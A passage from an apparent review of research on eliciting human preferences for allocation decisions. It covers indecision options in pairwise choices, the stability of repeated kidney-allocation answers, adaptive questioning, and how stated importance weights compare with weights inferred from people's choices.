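In all of these simulations, simulated people who found a question hard still answered from their weights, with some added error. Real people may do something else, such as choose at random or go with whatever comes to mind first. Flanigan and Si simulated such answers for people in the two undecided states they describe, conflict and indifference.

In these simulations, a person is indifferent if the reasons on the two sides total less than 0.25, and conflicted if they total more but the two sides differ by less than a quarter of that total. Each decision involved five candidates with five features, and a Bayesian active learner asked about two candidates at a time. The learner assumed every answer followed a standard random utility model. Flanigan and Si repeated the test for 40 sets of true weights. They used only wishes that a person can judge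 one case at a time, which excludes inseparable priorities.

When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, went by the most important feature that clearly favored one candidate, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights had clear errors, at 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the decisions made with them were mostly fine. The table gives the average loss as a share of the typical score gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest such gap.

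| How the person settles undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important clear feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average losses are small because a moderate error in the weights seldom changes which of five random candidates comes first, and when it does, the top candidates usually have similar scores. The worst case is an unusual set of candidates for which the error matters most. A charity that allocates thousands of donations might accept an average loss of 1%, but the same loss would be harder to accept in organ allocation, where one patient bears all the harm of a bad decision.

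How people settle hard cases also affects the error. Deciding by the most important feature added about 0.13 to that feature's share of the total weight and exaggerated it in 38 of the 40 runs. Favouring similar candidates pulled the weights towards the person's own characteristics in 35 of 40. Coin flips caused neither bias. Favouring similar candidates is the most worrying of the three, because a stakeholder with influence over an algorithm would steer resources towards people like themselves, perhaps without realising it.

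Some details of the set-up probably make the losses look smaller. The true weights tended to put most of the importance on one or two features, and someone who cares mainly about one feature loses little by deciding on that feature alone. The features were also independent. The same error in the weights could have changed more decisions if the features had been correlated.

### Letting people say they are undecided

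Flanigan and Si then let people report indecision, and gave the learner a model that could use these reports. An undecided answer is informative because it confines the weights to a band. In a forced choice between recipients A and B, an error-free answer shows only whether poverty's share of the total weight is below or above 0.4. Suppose the person can also answer "torn", with the threshold for conflict at 0.25. Picking A then means a share below 0.29, picking B means a share above 0.53, and "torn" means a share in between. The definite answers also become more informative, because the person gives them only when the case is clear.

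With both thresholds at 0.4, when people could report indecision, the total error in the weights (the sum of the errors on the five features) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these people settled hard cases exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse than forcing a choice, and left an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. The discarded questions aren't a random sample, so the remaining answers are unrepresentative.

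The effect on decisions was smaller in absolute terms. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03% with reported indecision and 1.2% with forced choices. A designer who only needs good decisions on typical cases might not notice the difference, but one who wants to show people their weights and ask them to endorse those weights would notice it.

A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference, so most of the gains didn't depend on people explaining why they were undecided. The learner could also estimate the two thresholds from the answers, with almost no loss of speed. Forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

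These results depend on people reporting indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding, and the learner would then treat laziness as evidence about their weights. The savings may also be smaller with random questions, because Flanigan and Si's active learner chose a useful mixture of clear and undecided cases.

### Stopping early when only the best option matters

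A hospital choosing one of 15 candidate policies needs to know only which one a person likes best, not a full set of weights, so questions about the bottom of the list are unnecessary. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents a method for cases like this. The person answers each comparison with a ratio, such as one option being three times as good as another. After every answer, the program ranks the options again and asks the person to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with.

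Comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 questions. In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, 45 adaptive questions found the truly best option nearly as often as all 105 did. With low noise, the 45 questions found it in 85.9% of runs and the full set in 85.5%. With high noise, where a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.6, the rates were 65.2% and 67.5%. After 30 questions, adaptive questioning found the best option more often than random questioning, by 8 percentage points with low noise and 12 with high noise. This agrees with Park and Collins and with the 2024 simulations of response noise.

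The authors also tested a rule that stops the questions early, once the program estimates at most a 10% chance that the leading option is more than 5% worse than the best one. With 11 or 15 options, the rule cut the number of questions after the initial set by between 11% and 36%. It cut the most when answers were consistent and the least when they were noisy, so it would help least the people who most need a short survey. In the noisiest setting with 15 options, 72% of the runs reached the maximum number of questions without meeting the rule.

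An older adaptive method, which the authors adjusted, performed about as well at choosing questions. The gain may therefore come mostly from focusing on the leading options, which several methods do, and less from the new method's details. The savings and the stopping rule don't apply directly to an algorithm that must rank recipients nobody has seen yet.

### Adaptive questions with real respondents

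*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an advantage found in simulation would carry over to people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers had generated 25 policies and estimated the results of each from UK data for April to July 2020. They described each policy by 16 features, including life years saved, overall survival, and survival and access to beds in six age groups.

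The method keeps every set of weights that fits the person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It then picks the question that will most improve the guaranteed score of its final recommendation, assuming the least helpful answer. Johnston and colleagues worked out the next question in advance for each of the 29,523 possible answer histories, so that a delay between questions wouldn't reveal the adaptive method.

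After exclusions, 193 people remained. Each answered a set of ten adaptive questions and a set of ten random ones, with the order of the sets randomized and three unrelated puzzles in between to reduce carry-over. The program recommended a policy based on each set, and in a final question the person chose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 people who expressed a preference, 94 (61%) chose the adaptive recommendation, a split that would be unlikely if they had been choosing at random. The other 38 were indifferent or were shown the same policy twice. The order of the sets made no detectable difference.

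So adaptive questions also did better than random ones with real people, who may have been inconsistent in ways that no simulation included. The number of questions saved is still unknown, because everyone answered the same number of each kind. To estimate it, the researchers would have had to continue the random questions until they led to a recommendation as popular as the adaptive one. The experiment also didn't test whether the learned weights were right. Ten answers can't determine 16 weights, and Johnston and colleagues don't claim that either recommendation was the person's favourite among the 25.

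The respondents were mostly young and white, and about half didn't work in healthcare. They also judged whole policies, and someone comparing individual patients might answer less consistently.

Every question in this survey let people say that they were indifferent. They did so in 9% of their answers, and more than half of them never used the option. These respondents, at least, didn't use it to avoid difficult choices. But 9% may be too few undecided answers to give savings as large as those in Flanigan and Si's simulations, and people who felt torn between two policies had no option for saying so.

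## Experiments that repeat or reword the question

A simulation has to assume how often people contradict themselves, but researchers can measure this in real people by asking the same question again on other days. The usual measure is *response stability*, the share of repetitions on which a person gives their most frequent answer. It is 100% for someone who never changes their answer and close to 50% for someone who answers at random. Other experiments keep the cases the same and change the form of the question, for example by adding an "equal" option or asking for a number instead of a choice. If the answers change, the model built from them depends partly on how the researcher asked.

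### The same six pairs for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online and asked them which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

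The smaller study described patients by life gained, child dependants, drinking before diagnosis and serious crimes. The larger used life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity, and it showed each of the six pairs twice per session. The analysis includes only people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. That left 19 of 30 recruits in the smaller study and 52 of 82 in the larger. Those who dropped out may have been less careful, so the results could overstate how consistently people answer.

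Three of the six pairs were easy, with one patient ahead on nearly every feature that differed. In the larger study, response stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on these pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three contested pairs. One contested pair compared a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited 5 years with a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited 3 years. The first patient received 53% of all choices, but the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

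Few of the changes were misclicks, since the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Stability on the pairs meant to be contested was higher in the smaller study, at 90% to 95%, but two of those three pairs did not divide people much.

The larger retest by Keswani and colleagues, with 404 people and eight features, found similar rates. On average, people went against their usual choice in between 6% and 20% of their answers to a repeated pair, and did so more often when the pair had more trade-offs. Only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed the three sessions needed to be included in the analysis. The two research teams also overlap, and both asked lay people about imaginary patients. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be more consistent, and patients with a personal stake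 might be more or less consistent.

### Do people change their rule or only their answers?

Six pairs give little information about how a person decides overall, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. They checked how often two models of the same person would favour the same patient across all possible pairs. For comparison, they simulated a person who applies a fixed list of priorities without mistakes. In the larger study, this simulated person gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, considers dependants only if the waits are equal, and so on down the list.

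| Average agreement between two models | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the simulated person | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different sessions of the same real person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even a perfectly consistent simulated person scores only about 88%, because 60 answers leave some uncertainty about the model. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change their decision model between sessions. But someone with fixed weights who sometimes erred on close pairs would also score below 88%, so the gap could come partly or entirely from noisy answers. A simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic error rate would have been a better benchmark.

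The table also makes people look only slightly more similar to themselves than to strangers. This is partly because the researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which had up to ten times as much data as models fitted to one session. With only one session per person, the agreement between strangers would probably have been lower.

Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of real change over time. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models trained on them agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but constant noise around fixed weights would not produce it. For the people whose answers and models were both least stable, a model trained on one session made more errors on later answers as time passed, in three of four tests. Part of this drift may come from fatigue, as people stop reading every line, and part from people working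 out what they think. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow changes in what people think, but Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't distinguish the two.

People whose answers are less stable are also harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also gathered kidney allocation choices over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted better than models that pooled whole groups or people with similar stability.

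### Close calls flip most

Boerstler and colleagues found little evidence that carelessness explained the changed answers. Leaving out answers that took less than three, six or nine seconds made almost no difference to stability. On contested pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either. The patients in one easy pair differed on five features, as they did in all three contested pairs, but its stability was 99%.

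How close the two patients were in the person's own view mattered most. The researchers estimated each person's weights and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. Stability on the contested pairs rose with the gap (a rank correlation of 0.54), as a random utility model predicts.

The test is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of the answers in the larger study. If someone flips on a pair, the fit moves that pair towards a tie. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and they also found more flips on close calls. Their measure has a different weakness, since a noisy person's fitted weights are small and make every pair look close. Each study avoids the other's main problem, so the finding that people flip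 more on close calls is probably sound.

As the theory predicted, people answer the most informative questions, those between nearly tied options, least reliably. They answer easy questions reliably, but more than 99% of choices on those went the same way, so the answers show almost nothing about how one person differs from another. If a person answers a close question correctly 87% of the time, each answer carries about 44% as much information as an error-free one. Close questions are therefore still more useful than easy ones, but a survey needs more than twice as many of them as it would if people made no errors.

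Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy from 87% to about 95% if the errors were independent. For fitting weights, asking three different close questions is usually better, because the fit already averages out errors across questions. The main reason to repeat a question is to measure how consistent the person's answers are.

### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

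Inconsistent answers to the same question limit how accurately any model can predict them. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability *p* each time a certain pair comes up. A model that always predicts A is right with probability *p*, and one that always predicts B is right with probability 1 − *p*. The best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of the two, which is the person's response stability in the long run. The highest possible held-out accuracy is the average of this figure over all the test questions.

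The ceiling is about 93% for the six repeated pairs in the larger study, and about 87% for the contested ones alone. It therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a survey full of close calls will make any model look worse.

Most surveys can't ask a question 20 times, but one repetition is enough for a rough estimate. Let *r* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 or −1 for a certain answer. Then

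chance that two answers match = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = (1 + *r*²)/2

best possible accuracy = (1 + |*r*|)/2

Because *r* lies between −1 and 1, |*r*| is never smaller than *r*², so the ceiling is at least as high as the share of answers that match, *m*. The ceiling is at most (1 + √(2*m* − 1))/2, which it reaches if the person is equally uncertain about every question. If 80% of a person's answers match when a researcher asks them again, no model that uses only the two cases can be expected to predict more than about 89% of them, and the ceiling may be as low as 80%. A model that was also given the person's answer from a minute earlier, or the fact that they were tired, could do better.

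A designer generally wants a model to reproduce a person's usual answer. Held-out accuracy understates how well a model does this, because it counts the person's occasional departures from that answer as the model's errors. On questions with 87% stability, a model that matches the usual answer every time scores 87%, and one that matches it nine times out of ten scores about 80%. The same correction applies when a researcher tests an explicit rule against someone's choices. The 56% accuracy of the shift-work models is also hard to interpret without knowing how stable the workers' answers were.

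### Indifference or error

Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some flips may not be errors. A person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday while following the same policy. If so, the designer should represent the person's judgment as a tie, which a lottery could settle. If flips are errors, the designer should follow the answer the person usually gives.

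Complete indifference can't explain most of the flips. Someone choosing at random would reach a stability of 80% or more only about 1% of the time over 20 repetitions, and about 11% of the time over ten. Yet on each contested pair, between a third and a half of the people had a stability of at least 80% but below 100%, meaning they leaned clearly towards one patient but sometimes chose the other. People also took longer to give unusual answers, which suggests that they were struggling with the choice and fits conflict better than indifference.

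For some people, though, stability on a contested pair was between 50% and 60%, and they can reasonably be described as indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients are not indifferent even when the person deciding is. Designers therefore have a reason to find out which pairs a person considers tied, most directly by letting people report ties, so that the algorithm doesn't settle those pairs arbitrarily when it is fitted.

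### An option to flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in 15 comparisons each. One group of 62 people could also "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The coin-flip group chose the more popular patient 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times (30% of answers). The forced group chose the more popular patient in 751 of 900 answers (83%).

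McElfresh and colleagues reject both the assumption that undecided people choose like everyone else and the assumption that they are indifferent. Under the first, the researchers could discard the coin flips, which would give the popular patient 89%. Under the second, each coin flip could count as half a vote for each patient, which would give 77%. The group forced to choose gave that patient 83%. The test treats the 15 answers from each person as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. If the percentages are taken at face value, people who would have flipped a coin choose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. They therefore lean towards that patient, but less than people who feel sure, which agrees with the evidence from repeated questions.

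A slight preference can badly distort a learned model. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did so. Suppose 95% of forced choices favored the lighter drinker. A logistic model would fit this by making one weekly drink worth about three times the scale of the noise, so a difference of five drinks would outweigh almost anything else. People who use alcohol only to break ties don't give it that much weight. Other questions in the survey would lower the weight, but the model cannot represent a tie-breaker.

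In a larger experiment, 132 people answered 40 comparisons each with the coin option, and 106 of them used it at least once. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for hesitation on each person's answers. The best-fitting model had 29 of these 106 people hesitating when the two patients score nearly the same, 22 when both patients have strong claims, and 11 when the scores are far apart. For another 30, a neural network that offers no explanation fit best. The fits used only 20 answers per person, so the individual classifications are uncertain, but hesitation clearly doesn't always mean that the two patients score nearly the same.

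This matters for the large savings Flanigan and Si found in simulations when people could report indecision, because their learner was given the correct meaning of an undecided answer. McElfresh and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't want to "play god" and would prefer someone else to take responsibility. Someone who flips a coin for that reason reveals very little about their weights.

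### Self-driving cars and equal treatment

The best-known dispute about forced choice concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The results suggested that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old, and high-status people over low-status people. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that these preferences appeared because the survey gave people no way to ask for equal treatment.

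One experiment randomly divided 2,352 people in the US and UK into two groups. For each feature, such as gender, the first group had to choose which of two kinds of people cars should be programmed to save. The second group could also choose to treat both kinds equally. The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% saving women over men. In the second group, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. If the two groups were alike, at least 85% of people would save women when forced to choose and would also prefer a car that ignores gender.

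Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They suggested that fewer people would have chosen the third option if it had used an equally valid wording, such as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a follow-up with 843 people, Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. The wording therefore explains part of the effect, but it can't explain most of it for gender and status.

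Awad and colleagues also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each feature after making their choices. The middle of the slider meant equal treatment. On the sliders, users still strongly favoured saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, younger people over older ones, and pedestrians who cross legally. The most common setting was equality for gender, fitness and two other features where the choices had shown only weak preferences. The two methods clearly disagreed only on status, where the choices favoured people of high status but users mostly set the slider to equality.

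The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's choices. People tend to stay near a starting point, so the sliders probably agree with the choices more than they would have otherwise. That makes the gap on status more convincing. The gap also suggests that a model learned from choices can contain a bias that the same people reject when they see it as a rule.

Whether people want age to count remains unresolved. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally when they had that option, but most slider users favoured the young. Awad and colleagues also note that users who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it in their original choices, and the learned weight on age would then have been near zero.

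Forcing a choice can give misleading results with explicit rules as well as with comparisons. Bigman and Gray asked both of their groups about general policies, so participants were stating rules, and the forced version still misled. A designer who asks someone to rank features by importance, without offering "this should not count" as an answer, risks the same mistake.

### Choosing and matching

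Changing the type of answer people give can also reverse their preference, even if the options stay the same. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing between two options with *matching*, in which the person fills in a missing number to make the options equally good.

One problem concerned road deaths in Israel. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Choosing X means paying $43 million more to save 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million for X, for example, would implicitly prefer Y, because X costs $55 million.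 Only 4% gave amounts that favoured X.

Tversky and colleagues suggested that this happens because the feature people consider more important, here lives, influences them more when they choose than when they match. People who are choosing look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas people who are matching have to work out an exchange rate. This explanation is less well established than the effect. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people either rated the attractiveness of gambles or named a price for them. The type of response changed the order of preference, but the results were inconsistent with the theory of Tversky and colleagues and fitted better with the idea that people use a different mental process for each type of question.

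The two methods can give different weights even if everyone answers carefully and consistently. A model learned from choices would put the value of a life above $614,000 for most people. The trade-off questions that decision analysts use to set explicit weights are matching questions, and these would put it below $614,000.

### Stated weights and the range of the scale

Explicit rules have no figure here comparable to the 87%, because these experiments on stated weights varied the question and did not repeat it to the same person days later. They found systematic errors instead. The best documented is the failure to adjust a weight when the range of its scale changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from eight studies of this error. Several use an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights fully and 0 if they don't adjust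 them at all. The average was 0.34 in two of the studies.

On the same index, the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* gave 0.12 for directly stated importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. In the food example, a person gave poverty 30 points when its scale ran from 0% to 60%, and should have given it 50 when the scale ran to 100%. The table shows roughly what happens if the index is the share of this increase that the person makes, with travel fixed at 30 points.

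| How the person gives the weight | Points for poverty | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance (0.12) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| Swing weight (0.62) | 42.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Full adjustment (1.0) | 50 | 35 | 40 |

By the person's own standards, the donation goes to the wrong recipient with direct importance weights and to the right one with swing weights, although by a smaller margin.

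The evidence is mixed. Monat lists one experiment with relatively high sensitivity to the list of options, in which students weighed the features of apartments. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found almost none when they asked students about apartments and sites for natural gas plants. Monat concludes that people have a general sense of how important something is and are reluctant to change it for a particular list of options. The recommended solution is to leave the weights alone and fix the ends of each scale at what the person considers a very good and a very bad value, so that the ends stay the same when the options change.

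This would suit an allocation algorithm, which has to score new cases. But von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights people gave over various stated ranges. They also found that the bias was smaller when they estimated the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. This favours inferring weights from judgements, but only modestly, because the regression weights also adjusted too little to the range.

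### Splitting a feature, and the choice of yardstick

Stated weights also depend on how finely the designer divides the list of features. Experiments by Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt in 1988 showed that people give a feature more total weight when the researcher splits it into parts. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) surveys other influences of this kind.

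Suppose someone has 60 points to hand out and gives 30 to travel time and 30 to poverty. If the designer splits poverty into two features, the poverty rate and the share of children in poverty, the person may give each of the three features 20 points. Poverty then gets 40 points and travel time only 20, although the person's views haven't changed. The designer can therefore influence the result, on purpose or by accident, by choosing how to list the features. Pairwise comparisons might have the same problem, since poverty would take up two lines on the screen and could attract more attention.

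Trade-off questions, which do best on range, require the researcher to choose one feature as a yardstick for the others, and that choice can bias the answers. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weigh three features of an apartment. The weights depended on whether the yardstick was the person's most or least important feature. Using both as yardsticks and combining the answers reduced the bias.

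Sun and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which the correct weights were known. Both swing weighting and a points method that starts from the least important feature gave too little weight to important features and too much to unimportant ones. Choices seem to err in the opposite direction. The important feature gained influence in the road-safety problem, and many people in the kidney retest relied increasingly on a single feature over the sessions. A person's stated weights can therefore look more balanced than the weights inferred from their choices, even when the underlying view is the same.

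## Experiments that compare stated weights with weights inferred from choices

If stated weights and choices err in opposite directions, a person's stated weights should differ from the weights inferred from their choices. Psychologists have tested this since about 1960. In the usual design, a person judges dozens or hundreds of cases that all have the same features, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements. The person separately states how much each feature counted, often by dividing 100 points among the features. Researchers call the first step *judgement analysis* and the person's knowledge of their own weights *self-insight*.

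In an early example, *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1969), two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in Standard & Poor's reports. The analysis described numerically how each broker used the factors. It also showed that both often interpreted one factor differently depending on another, which a plain list of weights can't express.

### Early doubts about self-knowledge

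The first experiments, reviewed in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978), cast doubt on stated weights. In one, people who predicted the growth of poor countries from four features said they used far more of the features than regression could detect in their judgements. In another, stockbrokers and students judged stocks on eight features. The students' average stated weights correlated 0.79 with the weights inferred from their judgements, but the brokers' correlated only 0.34. The researchers suggested that experienced brokers judged more or less automatically and paid little attention to how they did it. In an influential 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that there were "serious discrepancies" between stated and computed weights.

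Nisbett and Wilson (1977) went further in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*. They argued that people usually explain their own judgements by working out which causes seem plausible, not by looking inward, and that an outsider from the same culture would give much the same explanation.

In the most direct test of this, women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how such details would influence their own ratings. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the details' actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility,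 the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

This is weaker evidence against explicit rules than it may seem. Each correlation covers only five details, and the "real effects" were differences between the average ratings of groups, so the experiment can't show whether any individual reader knew her own weights. The readers also didn't know which details the researchers had varied, whereas an allocation survey lists the features on the screen and the person knows that the task is to weigh them. The experiment is more useful as a warning about unlisted influences, such as the order of the cases.

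### Problems with the early comparisons

Some of the early mismatches came from how researchers calculated the inferred weights. Several studies measured a feature's importance by the share of variation in the judgements that it explained. When features are uncorrelated and equally spread, that share grows with the square of the weight. If a person gives travel time 30 points and poverty 15, travel time has two-thirds of the total weight but explains 900/(900 + 225), or 80%, of the variation. A person who correctly reports a two-to-one ratio therefore seems to exaggerate the importance of poverty. John and Edwards note that the two brokers' stated weights in the 1969 study agreed closely with the plain size of each factor's effect and less well with the squared measure. But the squared measure can't explain the 0.34 for the later group of brokers, because that study used plain effect sizes.

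Correlated features cause a different problem. When two features rise and fall together, a regression can't easily tell which one the person responded to. In a study in which 14 people judged hypothetical instructors on ten qualities, the rankings of the qualities by stated importance and by regression weight had an average correlation of 0.55. But many regression weights were negative for qualities that should count in an instructor's favour. John and Edwards suspect that the regression estimated these weights badly, so people may have known their own weights better than the 0.55 correlation suggests.

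Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, explains that tests of self-insight compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. A mismatch could therefore come from an error in either attempt.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by teaching people a policy, so the correct weights are known. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) taught 17 students to price diamonds from their cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. In the first of two experiments, nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds and saw the true price after each estimate. Apart from a little random variation, a point of carat rating added $400 to the price, a point of cut $200, a point of clarity $100 and a point of colour $50. The students then ranked the features and stated the ratios between the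 features' weights.

Overall, prices calculated from the students' stated weights closely matched those calculated from the true weights. The students' own price estimates were much less accurate. In the last 50 rounds of the first experiment, these estimates typically had a correlation of 0.76 with the true prices, while the carat rating alone would have reached 0.84. For three of the nine students, the stated weights also fitted their recent estimates poorly. So the students could describe the policy better than they could apply it, and a model inferred from their estimates would have reproduced some of their mistakes. But they had just had 100 rounds of feedback from a formula that was a weighted sum, and nobody gets such feedback on how much a patient's age should matter.

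People may also find it easier to recognise a policy than to state one. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people can pick out their own inferred policy from a set that includes other people's. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had inferred statistically. Recognising a policy doesn't mean endorsing it, since a doctor can recognise a prescribing habit and want to break it.

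### Recent experiments on self-insight

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that older experiments underestimated self-insight because they assumed that everybody combines features in a weighted sum. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine features for each option. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, along with several simpler rules, such as deciding on a single feature or counting every relevant feature equally. The weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of people.

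After making their choices, people reported how much they had cared about each feature. For the average person, the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. People were less accurate about which simplifying rules they had used, with between 35% and 47% reporting them correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

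Roughly half of the people in the home studies used only one feature, which is easy to report. When these people were excluded, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that outsiders would do as well as the participants, but the observers' average correlation was about 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The gap doesn't prove that participants observed their own thinking, since they may have known other things about themselves, such as what they had disliked about past homes.

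The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

The conditions favoured self-insight, because the instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the features appeared in a neat table. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found far less self-insight. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods with nine features, only 12.9% named the same most important feature that their choices implied. Picking at random would match about 11% of the time. However, 27 choices give a very rough estimate of nine weights, so many of the mismatches could come from errors in the inferred weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed about that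 many to measure an individual's weights accurately.

### Stated importance and conjoint analysis

Market researchers have a practical interest in the same comparison. In *conjoint analysis*, people rate or choose between whole products, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature contributed. The cheaper *self-explicated* method is to ask people directly how important each feature is. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, put commercial use of conjoint analysis at about 400 applications a year in the early 1980s and probably more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s, and attribute its popularity partly to a "presumed superiority" over simpler techniques.

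The tests don't consistently support that presumption. In the 1990s, researchers asked people which features mattered most to them, then asked conjoint questions about only those features. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, but the difference was not statistically significant. More recently, an adaptive method of stating weights outperformed a widely used adaptive form of conjoint analysis.

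In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between three hypothetical homes 14 times, with six features per home, and then to divide 100% among the features according to how much each had counted. The next day, 239 people repeated both tasks with new homes. The table shows how often each kind of weight predicted the person's choice, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

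| Weights | Choices made on the same day | Choices made on the other day |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from choices | 93% | 83% to 84% |
| Stated | 82% to 83% | 81% to 82% |

The inferred weights look much better on the same day because the researchers fitted them to those choices. On the other day's choices, their lead shrinks from about ten percentage points to about two. The stated weights were also more stable, with a correlation of 0.76 across the two days for the average feature, against 0.47 for the inferred weights. Part of that stability could come from people remembering the percentages they gave a day earlier.

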